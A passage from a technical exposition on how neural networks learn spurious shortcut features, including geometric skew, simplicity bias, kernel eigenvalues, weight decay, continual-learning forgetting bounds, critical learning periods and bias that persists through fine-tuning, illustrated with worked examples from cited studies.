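0.2·w_C + w_S ≥ 1 (ambiguous animal, usual background)

w_C − w_S ≥ 1 (clear animal, unusual background).

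Without the shortcut, w_C has to be 5. With it, w_C = 1.67 and w_S = 0.67 are enough, and the weight vector has length 1.80 instead of 5. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the background. For an ambiguous cow on sand, its score is 0.2 × 1.67 − 0.67 = −0.33 times the label, so it misclassifies the animal, which the classifier that used only C would have classified correctly.

The skew comes from sample size, since ambiguous animals are equally common on both backgrounds in the world at large. On handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the max-margin classifier needs larger weights as the number of training images grows. They did not explain this, though they suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult cases. Let m be the weight length needed to classify the counterexamples (the examples where the shortcut disagrees with the label)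 using core features alone, divided by the length needed to classify all the examples that way. They proved that

1 − 2√m ≤ w_S ≤ 1/m − 1.

In the example, m is 1/5 and the bounds of 0.11 and 4 are loose. They are more informative when m is near 0 or 1. As the counterexamples disappear, m approaches 0 and w_S must be at least close to 1, which is enough for a reversed shortcut to overturn a prediction with a margin of 1. If the shortcut's correlation disappears instead, m approaches 1 and w_S must approach 0.

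Repeating the few counterexamples until they are as common as the other examples removes a statistical skew but leaves a geometric skew in place, because copies add no new constraints. Removing the geometric skew requires new counterexamples, including difficult ones.

### Simple features are learned first

In these examples the model receives the core feature as a single number. A real network has to compute shapes from pixels, while it can read a background's colour almost directly from the raw input. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions of the input before complicated ones, which is called simplicity bias.

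A label that is the product of two inputs is hard to learn. As with A and B earlier, neither input correlates with the label, so the first step of a linear model gives both a weight of zero. A network with a hidden layer can learn the product, but it needs neurons that respond to the right combinations, and the gradients towards such neurons are small at first. A single input that agrees with the label most of the time doesn't need these neurons, and its gradient is larger from the start.

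LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a formal version of this in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input has d coordinates, all +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, so it is +1 exactly when the first two coordinates differ (the "exclusive or", or XOR). The third coordinate is the shortcut, which disagrees with the label in a fraction λ of examples. The other coordinates are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Stochastic gradient descent trains both layers together, with a fresh batch of examples at each step.

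The theorem requires small initial weights, a small learning rate, a sufficiently wide hidden layer and large batches. It also requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows. Under these conditions, with probability approaching 1 as d grows, the network reaches close to 100% accuracy on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and close to 0% where it disagrees. The number of steps this takes is at most on the order of log(d) divided by the learning rate. By then, the network has seen roughly as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, and the core feature has determined the label perfectly throughout.

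The proof follows training through two stages. At first, the part of each neuron that responds to the shortcut and the part that responds to XOR both grow exponentially, but the shortcut part receives an additional push that is larger by a factor of about √d. Soon the network classifies nearly all examples confidently using the shortcut alone. Confidently correct predictions produce tiny gradients, so the XOR part almost stops growing.

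The theorem does not cover the more ordinary case in which a fixed share of examples, say 5%, contradicts the shortcut, because its condition on λ makes counterexamples vanishingly rare as d grows. It also describes the network at only one moment in training, so it does not rule out XOR taking over later. For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar provide simulations and a calculation for one idealised neuron. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500, while the shortcut remained in others.

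In the calculation, the shortcut part settles at size √γ, where γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ). The XOR part then grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)γ. If the XOR part starts at 0.01, it takes 11 units of training time to reach the same size as the shortcut part when λ is 20%, 18 units at 5%, 59 at 1% and 404 at 0.1%. With a perfect shortcut (λ = 0), it never reaches that size.

### How far a shortcut slows the core feature

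Researchers had seen this pattern in experiments before anyone proved it. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on labels equal to the product of c input bits, with a shortcut equal to the product of s other bits, where s was usually smaller than c. They also estimated the gradients at the start of training. With n inputs in all and a shortcut that agrees with the label with probability p, their formulas make the initial gradient towards the shortcut larger than the one towards the core feature by a factor of the order of

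(2p − 1)·n^((c − s)/2).

The term 2p − 1 is the shortcut's correlation with the label, as in the linear model, and the other term measures how much simpler the shortcut is than the core feature. Because the two terms are multiplied, a weakly correlated shortcut can still be learned first if it is much simpler.

Networks learned the core feature later when the shortcut was stronger or simpler. The delay was small until the shortcut agreed with the label about 80% of the time, then rose steeply. Given unlimited fresh examples, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at 99% agreement, but when the dataset was fixed, strong shortcuts left them permanently less accurate.

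Qiu and colleagues explain the delay with a short calculation. Suppose one part of the network has already learned the shortcut as well as possible, so that it assigns probability p to the label the shortcut indicates. Where the shortcut is right, which happens with probability p, the remaining error is 1 − p. Where it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, the remaining error is p. The average error left to drive the rest of the network is then 2p(1 − p), compared with ½ if there were no shortcut. The gradient towards the core feature therefore shrinks by the factor

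2p(1 − p)/½ = 4p(1 − p) = 1 − r²,

where r = 2p − 1 is the shortcut's correlation with the label.

This factor also applies to the four earlier rounds, because C and S are independent given the label there too. Once a network has learned S, the gradient towards C is 19% of its normal size in round 1, 51% in round 2, 100% in round 3 and 36% in round 4. The gradient shrinks in round 4 even though r is negative, because a network that learns to reverse the shortcut has as little error left as it would with a positive r of the same size.

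The networks also kept the shortcut after they had learned the core feature, especially when p was high. At around p = 0.6 they partly forgot the shortcut. One reason they kept it, shown in the table of weights above, is that some weight on the shortcut lowers the loss a little further as long as the weight on the core feature is finite.

Networks sometimes learn the core feature and the shortcut at the same time. Qiu and colleagues found this on "staircase" functions, where learning simple terms helps with the more complicated ones. The finding undermines a popular family of remedies that stop training early, treat the examples the network gets wrong as the ones that contradict the shortcut, and give them more weight in a second training run. On the harder staircase data, the examples selected this way overlapped poorly with the true counterexamples, and the second run did not improve accuracy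 on the counterexamples.

### The kernel view

A different line of theory describes the speed of learning without following individual neurons. For a network f with weights w, the neural tangent kernel is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to all the weights. The kernel measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output for x. In extremely wide networks, K stays practically constant during training. With the squared loss, we can then split the training error into independent components, one for each eigenvector of the matrix of kernel values. The component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue κ shrinks as e^(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate, so the network learns directions with large eigenvalues first.

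Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, worked out these eigenvalues for linear networks on clustered data. (An eigenfunction is the counterpart of an eigenvector when the data form a continuous distribution.) Cows on grass would be one large cluster, and cows on sand a small one. If the cluster centres are at right angles, the eigenvalue for the direction of cluster k is

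(average variance within clusters) + (share of data in cluster k) × (squared length of its centre).

If the cluster centres have length 1 and the variance is 0.25, a cluster with 45% of the data has an eigenvalue of 0.70 and one with 5% has an eigenvalue of 0.30. The network therefore learns the large cluster more than twice as fast.

The imbalance remains after training. In the best linear fit, the weight on each direction is the cluster's share times the length of its centre, divided by the eigenvalue, which gives 0.64 for the large cluster and 0.17 for the small one. Without variation within the clusters, both weights would be 1. This variation is therefore a cause of the imbalance that the geometric skew doesn't cover. Lim and colleagues examined a remedy that penalises large outputs to keep the network away from the max-margin solution. They proved that with a strong penalty the network's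 decision boundary approaches the one from the squared loss, which still leans towards the large clusters.

The kernel's link to correlation strength is less direct, because K depends on the inputs and not on the labels. A feature's correlation with the label determines how much of the label lies along a given direction, and the eigenvalue determines how quickly the network learns that part. Lim and colleagues call these two properties predictability and availability. In their setting, a strong shortcut also raises availability, because it groups most of the examples into a few large clusters.

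If P(Y|X) changes between rounds but the inputs do not, the eigenvalues at the start of training stay the same, so the network learns the same directions at the same speeds, but towards different targets. In the two-feature example, the inputs also change: C and S match less often in round 4 than in round 1, so the eigenvalue for the direction C + S falls from 1.54 to 0.52.

In a more realistic test, Lim and colleagues measured availability in ResNet-18, a standard image network, using photographs of birds and of celebrities. The shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels despite their lower predictability. However, the researchers identified the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions, so they had selected labels those predictions already favored. The result was cleaner for images of digits with a patch in the corner, where larger patches had higher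 availability.

### What happens when a shortcut stops being perfect

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, varied the strength of a shortcut. They put a coloured border around each CIFAR-10 training image, with one colour for each of the ten classes. An image had its own class's colour with a fixed probability and one of the other nine colours otherwise. They then tested the networks on images without borders.

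| Chance of the matching colour | Correlation of a colour with its class | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.44 | 78.2% |
| 80% | 0.78 | 74.8% |
| 95% | 0.94 | 58.5% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 10.2% |

Truong and Truong use "correlation" to mean the matching probability. With ten colours, a border that carried no information would match 10% of the time, so the border is a useful shortcut even in the 50% condition. The middle column gives the ordinary correlation between having a particular colour and belonging to that colour's class.

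When the shortcut is perfect, accuracy is no better than random guessing. A network that uses only the border makes no training errors, so nothing in the data trains it to use the objects. Counterexamples in 5% of the images, or about 2,500 of the 50,000 training images, raised accuracy to 58.5%. Increasing their share from 5% to 20% added 16.3 percentage points of accuracy, and increasing it from 20% to 50% added only 3.4.

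When a developer retrains from scratch, slightly weakening a shortcut can have a large effect or almost none, depending on how strong the shortcut was before. A fall from 100% to 95% agreement between the shortcut and the label is a small change in correlation, but it changes what the network learns about the objects.

The sweep has no condition between 95% and 100%, so it can't show how many counterexamples are needed. LaBonte and Muthukumar's idealised neuron suggests a gradual change, with learning times that grow rapidly as counterexamples become rare. The geometric skew is another reason for caution, because a network can easily fit a few dozen counterexamples without learning a rule that covers new ones. All these networks started from random weights, so the results do not carry over to a network warm-started from a round in which the shortcut was perfect.

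The choice of network and normalisation mattered as much as the shortcut's strength. With 95% matching borders, a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation (a step that rescales the signals inside the network) reached 78.1% accuracy on clean images, about the same as the small network in the table reached with 50% matching borders. The ResNet reached 69.8% without normalisation and 50.5% with a different kind of normalisation. These comparisons rest on one run each.

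### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, which favours solutions with small weights. Truong and Truong propose that this is what makes networks abandon shortcuts. In their theory, a network that relies on a shortcut has larger weights than one that uses the real features, so weight decay gradually moves it from the first solution to the second. If V₁ and V₂ are the squared lengths of the two weight vectors, the move takes a time proportional to

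log(V₁/V₂) / (learning rate × weight decay).

Very weak decay would then leave the shortcut in place, moderate decay would remove it after a delay, and very strong decay would prevent the network from learning at all.

The small network did not behave this way, and the delay did not follow the formula either. With 95% matching borders, the network's clean accuracy was 58–69% under weak weight decay, 55–58% under moderate decay and 26–44% under strong decay. The ResNet fit the theory better, reaching 73.9% under weak decay, 78.1% under moderate decay and 74.7% under strong decay with batch normalisation. On photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds, accuracy in the worst group (one of the four combinations of bird and background) stayed between about 7% and 9% regardless of weight decay.

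The theory also has a gap. Its proof calculates how fast weight decay shrinks the weights while the loss gradient is zero, but shrinking the weights does not necessarily make the network use real features. In the experiments, the weights shrank by about two thirds under both kinds of normalisation, yet clean accuracy differed by almost 28 points.

The central assumption, that shortcuts take larger weights, conflicts with the geometric skew. In the ambiguous-cow example, the solution that uses the shortcut has a weight length of 1.80 and the one without it has a length of 5, so weight decay would favour the shortcut. Which solution has the smaller weights depends on the data. When C is always equally clear, the smallest weights that achieve a margin of 1 leave S out, so moderate decay could help. Very strong decay would still not help, because it keeps both weights near zero, where the gradients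 are still proportional to the correlations, and S would keep about 0.9 times the weight of C.

The evidence is better for another setting, the learning rate. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that higher learning rates made networks rely less on shortcuts in tests on artificial data, altered images and ordinary photographs. They attribute the effect to confident mistakes on counterexamples. These mistakes produce the largest gradients under the logistic loss, which would push the network away from the shortcut.

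### Features that are represented and features that are used

A network can contain a feature without relying on it. The last layer of a typical classifier computes a weighted sum of the outputs h₁, h₂, … of the neurons below it:

f(x) = a₁h₁(x) + a₂h₂(x) + …

A feature is represented if some choice of the weights a₁, a₂, … would recover it from those neurons, and used if the network's actual weights make the output depend on it. Qiu and colleagues measured both on data in which the core feature and the shortcut were unrelated. They measured use as the correlation between the network's prediction and the feature, and representation as the same correlation after refitting the last layer to predict the feature.

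Last-layer retraining can stop a network from using a shortcut that it still represents. The developer freezes everything below the last layer and fits new values for the last-layer weights a₁, a₂, … on data in which the shortcut is uninformative. Suppose one neuron outputs C and another outputs S. After training on round 1, the best last layer computes 1.39·C + 2.94·S. If we refit it on data in which S agrees with the label only half the time, it computes 1.39·C + 0·S. The second neuron still outputs S, so a later refit could make the network use the shortcut again.

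In the networks of Qiu and colleagues, refitting reduced the shortcut's share of the last-layer weight. In the task with products of bits, the average last-layer weight was 1.53 for neurons that responded to the core feature and 0.97 for neurons that responded to the shortcut. After refitting on balanced data, the averages were 0.57 and 0.01. Refitting on the original data, in which the shortcut still predicted the label, reduced the shortcut's share by less, with averages of 0.57 and 0.16.

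This works only if different neurons, or combinations of neurons, carry the two features. If the hidden layer supplied only the sum C + S, no choice of last-layer weights could remove S and keep C. Qiu and colleagues argue that networks separate the two on their own. Their plots of individual neurons' weights in the artificial tasks support this.

Their evidence from photographs is weaker. On the bird images, 135 neurons had sizeable weights when the last layer predicted the bird and 72 did when it predicted the background, with only 6 neurons in both groups. But 1,622 neurons were active before refitting, and random selections of 135 and 72 of them would also share about 6. Both features were still easy to recover, with correlations of about 0.83, and remained so after the researchers removed the shared neurons.

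Refitting the last layer also can't supply a core feature that the lower layers never learned. In a difficult task, photographs of cats and dogs were paired with photographs of trucks and cars, which served as the shortcut. Refitting on balanced data raised the correlation between predictions and the core feature from 0.375 to 0.55, compared with 0.70 for a network trained on balanced data from the start.

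## What earlier rounds leave behind in the model

Most of the networks in the previous section started from random weights. A warm-started network begins with the weights from earlier rounds, so it keeps whatever reliance on shortcuts it learned then. Training on new data sometimes removes this reliance completely, but sometimes part of it remains permanently.

### When the starting weights do not matter

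A warm start doesn't affect the final model if the loss has a single minimum and training reaches it. Logistic regression on the four-round example has a single minimum because its loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and every combination of C, S and the label occurs in every round. In round 4 the weights at that minimum are 1.39 for C and −2.20 for S, and training arrives at them whether it starts from zero or from the weights of round 1. The experiment by Ash and Adams is consistent with this, since the warm start reduced accuracy far less for logistic regression than for the neural network.

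Developers often stop before training reaches the minimum. Take a model that uses only S, trained fully on round 1 and then on data from round 4, where S agrees with the label with probability p = 0.10. Under the logistic loss, its weight w changes at the rate

p − σ(w), with σ as defined in the previous section.

If w starts at its old value of 2.94, it falls to 0.22 by training time 4 and crosses zero at about 4.5. If w starts at zero, it reaches −1.03 by time 4. A developer who stopped training the warm-started model at time 4 would deploy a model that still follows S in its old direction and is wrong 90% of the time. With enough further training, w ends at −2.20 from either starting point.

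In other cases, the starting weights affect the result however long training runs. If the model has more weights than the data can determine, many settings of the weights fit equally well, and which one training finds depends on where it starts. The loss of a neural network can also have several basins, or valleys with their own lowest points, and training usually ends in the one where it began.

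### The nearest fit

For a linear model with more weights than training examples, we can say exactly which setting training finds. The gradient of the squared loss on an example is a multiple of the input x, so every step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. The weights never move in any other direction. The settings that fit the data form a flat set at right angles to these directions, so training ends at the point of this set closest to where it started. With a single example, the new weights are

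w + (y − w·x)/‖x‖² · x.

This is the update in Stefan Kaczmarz's 1937 method for solving linear equations. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) describes the method as picking one equation at a time and moving to the solution of that equation nearest to the current point. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) applies the same equivalence to whole rounds of data, treating each round as a block of equations.

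Suppose a core feature C always equals the label, and each round brings a new shortcut that equals the label in that round and is zero in all others. For instance, each year's photographs of cows and camels might come from a different agency, which puts one watermark on its cow photographs and another on its camel photographs.

A model fits round k if w_C + w_k = 1. Training on round 1 from zero gives both features a weight of ½, because the data treat them alike. In round 2 the new shortcut starts with no weight, so the model's output is only half of what it should be. Gradient descent splits the missing half equally, which raises C to ¾ and gives the new shortcut ¼. Every further round halves the gap again:

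w_C = 1 − 2^(−t) after t rounds, and w_k = 2^(−k) for the shortcut of round k.

The shortcut of round k keeps this weight permanently, because it is zero in all later data and its weight receives no gradient.

Suppose the developer keeps all the data and fits T rounds jointly, starting from zero weights. Gradient descent then finds the smallest weights that fit every round. Each shortcut must have weight 1 − w_C, so the squared length of the weight vector is w_C² + T(1 − w_C)², which is smallest at w_C = T/(T + 1).

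| Rounds so far | Weight of C, trained in sequence | Weight of round 1's shortcut, in sequence | Weight of C, fitted jointly | Weight of each shortcut, fitted jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

Training from scratch on the newest round alone would give C a weight of 0.50 every time. The warm start gives C more weight than either kind of training from scratch, but it also keeps the first shortcut at a weight of 0.50. If round 1's watermarks came back after round 4 with cow and camel swapped, the sequentially trained model would output 0.94 − 0.50 = 0.44 times the label and the jointly trained one 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 times, so both would still classify the pictures correctly. If all four agencies' watermarks appeared together on each picture, all swapped, both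 models would output exactly zero, because each update adds equal amounts to C and to one shortcut, and the shortcut weights therefore always add up to the weight of C.

The numbers in this illustration depend on its setup. If the watermarks are more prominent and take the values +2 and −2, the weight of C closes only a fifth of the remaining gap per round and reaches 0.59 after four rounds. A swapped watermark from round 1 then contributes −0.80, and the model misclassifies the animal. With the logistic loss instead of the squared loss, the weight of C would keep growing, as in the previous section, and an old shortcut would slowly lose importance relative to it.

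The assumption that old shortcuts disappear from the data has the largest effect. If round 1's watermarks instead stayed in the data and appeared at random on either animal, the model could fit round 2 only if w_1 = 0. Training would then remove the old shortcut at once, while C would still rise to ¾. In general, training removes a shortcut when the new data contain it without the correlation, but leaves its weight unchanged when the new data don't contain it.

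### How much such a model forgets

After round 4, the sequentially trained model outputs 1.44 times the label on round 1's data, which it once fit exactly. Theorists call this loss of fit forgetting. Evron and colleagues define it as the rise in loss on each round's data since the model learned that round, averaged over the rounds so far. In the watermark example, forgetting after t rounds is the average of ½(2^(−k) − 2^(−t))² over rounds k = 1 to t. This approaches 1/(6t), so forgetting goes to zero as the rounds accumulate.

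Evron and colleagues proved a general bound on how quickly forgetting falls in linear regression when rounds are drawn at random from a fixed pool and the model is trained to convergence on each. An earlier bound was proportional to (d − r)/k after k rounds, where d is the number of weights and r is the average number of independent directions in a round's data. That bound is too loose to be informative for a model with millions of weights. The new one falls at least as fast as k^(−1/4), whatever the number of weights. Even if each round comes up only once, the same bound holds with the pool size in place of k, so a random order is enough to limit forgetting.

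Later work improved the rate quickly. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026) reached k^(−3/4) for the underlying algorithm. Dereziński and Dong then obtained 1/k, which is the best possible, with a proof by two AI models. Gemini Deep Think found a link to operator theory but gave no valid proof, and ChatGPT Pro supplied one. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, gave a simpler proof and an explicit bound for a model that starts from zero:

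expected forgetting ≤ 10 · R² · ‖w*‖² / k.

Here w* is a weight vector that fits every round, and R is the largest operator norm of any round's data matrix (for a round with one example, the length of the input vector). For classification they proved the same rate up to a factor of log² k. Making the bound ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds under k^(−1/4) and ten times as many under 1/k.

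Real drift rarely comes in random order. The shortcut in the four-round example weakens steadily and then reverses, and a shop's data follow the seasons. Evron and colleagues cite earlier work showing that forgetting never vanishes for some fixed orders. For a repeating cycle of T rounds, worst-case forgetting is at least of the order of T²/k. For a twelve-month cycle, that is 144 times the 1/k for a random order, ignoring constants.

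Low measured forgetting is also not evidence that the model relies on core features. In the watermark example, forgetting goes to zero while the first shortcut keeps half its possible weight. The measure covers only data from rounds the model has trained on, none of which contains a swapped watermark.

### When no single model fits every round

All these rates assume that some setting of the weights fits every round perfectly. Evron and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out tasks that contradict each other, where forgetting the earlier task would help.

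Reversing a shortcut does not by itself break the assumption that one set of weights can fit every round. Suppose C always equals the label, while the shortcut S equals the label in round 1 and its opposite in round 2. Weights of 1 for C and 0 for S then fit both rounds, and training in sequence reaches them in round 2. Round 1 sets both weights to ½. The output at the start of round 2 is therefore ½ − ½ = 0, so the update adds ½ to the weight on C and subtracts ½ from the weight on S, which removes the shortcut completely after one reversal.

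The assumption fails if the model cannot detect C. Fitting the data then requires a weight of 1 for S in round 1 and −1 in round 2. A bound on forgetting would be undesirable in this case, because a model that still fitted round 1 would be wrong about everything in round 2. Noise also breaks the assumption. In the original four-round example, C is wrong 20% of the time, so identical inputs carry different labels and no weights fit even one round. However, the loss in that example again has a single minimum, so a long enough round of training removes the effects of earlier rounds.

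Large networks fall between these cases. No two photographs are identical, so a network with enough weights can fit every picture in every round, including the mislabelled ones, by memorising details. The assumption then holds even when the correlation between background and label reverses, but a bound on the loss for memorised pictures does not limit the loss on new ones.

Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extended the nearest-fit account to networks of any depth that are homogeneous, which means that multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks without constant terms have this property. In each round the learner minimises

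(logistic loss on the current round) + λ · ‖new weights − old weights‖².

They proved that, as λ shrinks towards zero, each round moves the weights, up to overall scale, to the nearest setting for which Y·f is at least 1 on all the round's examples.

For a linear model, these settings form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set, but for a deep network they may not. Suppose a network outputs u·v·x and has to output at least 1 when x = 1. It can do so with both weights positive or both negative, but no path between the two keeps fitting the data. The starting weights affect which signs it ends up with. When the sets are non-convex, moving to the nearest fit of one task and then of the next can fail to reach a setting that fits both, even though one exists. Schliserman and colleagues found such a failure in a model with only four weights and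 two tasks. They also showed that if the weights start close enough to a setting that fits every task, and the network meets certain regularity conditions, they converge to such a setting at a geometric rate under random and cyclic task orders. A network that has just learned a strong shortcut might not start close enough.

### Deficits early in training

Experiments had already shown that early data can have a lasting effect on deep networks. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) borrowed the idea of a critical period from neuroscience, where it means a window early in life in which a temporary deficit, such as a cataract, does permanent damage. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and blurred the images for the first part of training by shrinking them from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarging them again. Every network then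 trained on sharp images for the same 160 epochs (passes through the data).

If the training images stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never recovered, and its final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images. In a second experiment, the blur lasted 40 epochs and began at different times. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving rapidly, and little or none when it came late.

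Other deficits had much weaker lasting effects. Networks first trained on upside-down images or permuted class labels soon reached normal accuracy. Replacing the images with white noise did lasting damage, but less than blurring them. Achille and colleagues attribute this difference to the network learning nothing about images from noise, but learning from blurred images that images contain no fine detail.

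In drift terminology, permuting the labels is an extreme concept shift and blurring changes only the inputs, yet blurring did the lasting harm. Permutation leaves the useful features as useful as before, so the network mainly has to reconnect them to new labels. Blurring removes fine detail, so the network learns to predict from coarse shapes and colours instead. This doesn't make concept shift harmless in general, because permuting the labels doesn't reproduce what happens when a shortcut's correlation with the label drifts and the core feature's does not. In that case, the relative usefulness of the two features changes.

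The shrinking learning rate in the main experiments can't be the only cause of the effect, which also appeared with a constant learning rate, though over a longer time scale. In the main experiments the rate fell by 3% per epoch, so after 100 epochs of blurred images, training on sharp images would have started at about 5% of the original rate. The effect also appeared with other networks and another optimiser, and it grew with the number of layers.

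Achille and colleagues also tracked the Fisher information of the weights, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter the predicted probabilities. It rose early in training and then fell while accuracy continued to improve, and the sensitivity to blur followed a similar curve. After a long period of training on blurred images, the upper layers held most of the Fisher information, and the middle layers remained underdeveloped even after many epochs of sharp images. These correlations do not establish why the network fails to reorganise.

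### Competition between features

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found a mechanism in a much simpler model. A deep linear network only multiplies its input by several weight matrices, so it can only compute linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because the weights multiply each other. Kleinman and colleagues gave the network two parallel pathways whose outputs add up, and temporarily stopped one from learning.

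Their equations carry over to a core feature and a shortcut that both equal the label. Let the network multiply each feature by its own chain of D weights, and let K_C and K_S be the products of the two chains, so that the output is K_C·C + K_S·S. If the weights within each chain are equal, gradient descent on the squared loss gives

rate of growth of K = D · K^(2 − 2/D) · (1 − K_C − K_S).

The last factor is the remaining error, which both features share. With D = 1, the factor containing K disappears and both features grow at the same rate. With D = 2, each grows at a rate proportional to its current size. With more layers, the larger one also grows faster relative to its size.

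Suppose the core feature is missing from the data at first, just as the blur removed fine detail. By the time it appears, K_S has reached 0.5 and K_C is still at its starting value of 0.01. Training then continues until the two add up to 1.

| Layers | Final K_S | Final K_C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.745 | 0.255 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.012 |

With one layer, the core feature gets half of what was left to learn, as in the watermark example. With two or three layers, it gets almost nothing, because the shortcut removes the remaining error before the core feature has grown. For the same reason, a strong shortcut slows the learning of a core feature within a single round. This can be reversed if the shortcut stops working in a later round, because the error then returns and K_C can grow.

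In Kleinman and colleagues' simulations with four layers, blocking one pathway for the first 150 epochs led the other pathway to learn every feature. A block in the middle of training affected only the features the network had not yet learned, and a late block had almost no effect. The complete network computed the same function at the end in all three cases, so the timing of the block affected which pathway stored the features but did not change the network's final predictions.

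The prediction task was matrix completion, where the network sees some entries of a table and fills in the rest. The network trained first on a table with a more complicated pattern (rank 10) and then on one with a simpler pattern (rank 5), each with 100 rows and 100 columns. With 2,000 known entries, long training on the first table made the network worse at completing the second, and this effect was larger in networks with more layers. The first table had no lasting effect when 3,000 or 4,000 entries were known, or when it had the simpler of the two patterns.

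A one-layer network also showed no effect, but it had little ability to lose, because training adjusts only the observed entries and cannot fill in the others. The finding about the amount of data is more useful because it fits the linear theory. When few weight settings fit the new data, the old weights have less influence on which one training reaches.

### Biases that survive fine-tuning

The most common warm start today is fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a model that someone else pretrained on a large dataset and continues training it on a smaller one. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested whether a shortcut from the first dataset survives fine-tuning, an effect they call bias transfer. They begin with the linear argument above, that a shortcut absent from the new data keeps its weight.

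Their first experiment planted a shortcut in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures. They then fine-tuned the resulting networks on other image collections without the squares. Adding the square to correctly classified test images caused errors more often in these networks than in networks pretrained on unaltered ImageNet. The effect was larger when they retrained only the last layer than when they retrained all of them, and it did not depend on how many ImageNet pictures had carried the square. When they retrained all layers, every other network design they tried was less affected than the ResNet-18 used in the main experiments.

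They then added the square to the fine-tuning images at random across classes, so that it no longer correlated with the label. This removed the bias when all layers were trainable, but some of it remained when only the last layer was.

A natural shortcut, using sex to predict age, was harder to remove. The researchers pretrained networks to tell old faces from young ones, using 4,000 old men, 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. Sex therefore agreed with the age label in 80% of the pictures (a correlation of 0.6). They then fine-tuned the networks on data without this correlation, using either 10,000 women, half of them old, or 2,500 faces from each of the four groups. In both cases, the networks remained more sensitive to sex than networks pretrained on balanced faces, whether the researchers retrained only the last layer or every layer.

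Biases that nobody planted also survive fine-tuning. Networks pretrained on ordinary ImageNet associate a chain-like pattern with the class "chain-link fence". After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no such class, an overlaid chain pattern still pushed their predictions towards particular classes. It had no such effect on networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They pretrained one network to classify faces as men or women and three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces respectively. They then fine-tuned all layers of each network on 1,024 pictures to recognise one of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the gap between women and men in the false-positive rate, the share of people without the attribute whom the network labels as having it. The network pretrained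 on sex was no more biased than the others for seven of the 11 attributes, but it was more biased for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes.

Pretraining mattered more when the attribute correlated strongly with sex in the new data and when the attribute was harder to see than sex. Its effect shrank with more data, and the gap between the pretrained networks closed at about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

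To correct a bias, researchers changed the make-up of the fine-tuning data and left the test data unchanged. In one case, they started with a widely used pretrained network called MoCo and fine-tuned it on data in which women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes.

| Women among those with the attribute, in fine-tuning data | False-positive gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (as in the test data) | −0.46 | 0.88 |
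| 30% | −0.27 | 0.88 |
| 40% | −0.05 | 0.85 |

Reweighting the existing pictures, which needs no new data, also helped, but less. The gap shrank from −0.45 to −0.34 at 30% and to −0.17 at 40%.

Wang and Russakovsky call such changes minor, but they are less minor when measured by correlation. If half the pictures show the attribute and half show women, moving from 20% to 40% cuts the absolute correlation between sex and the attribute from 0.6 to 0.2.

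Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. This explains the yellow square bias, which full fine-tuning on rebalanced data removed, but not the bias in the faces, which survived full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced pictures. That is more than twice the number at which Wang and Russakovsky's networks converged.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups measured different things. Salman and colleagues compared networks with biased and unbiased pretraining on the same new data, which isolates the effect of the earlier round. In their correction experiment, Wang and Russakovsky measured the total bias of a fine-tuned network. Part of that bias comes from the fine-tuning data, so reducing the correlation there would lower the total even if pretraining had left no bias behind. A network can therefore have an acceptably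 small total bias and still be affected by its pretraining.

The pretraining tasks also differed. Salman and colleagues' networks had learned to use sex to predict age, which was also the new task. Wang and Russakovsky's networks had learned to recognise sex, but not to use it to predict the new attribute. One could easily test whether this matters by pretraining on each kind of task, fine-tuning all layers on increasingly large balanced datasets, and recording both the total gap and the difference from an unbiased starting point.

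### How far the order of training decides the result

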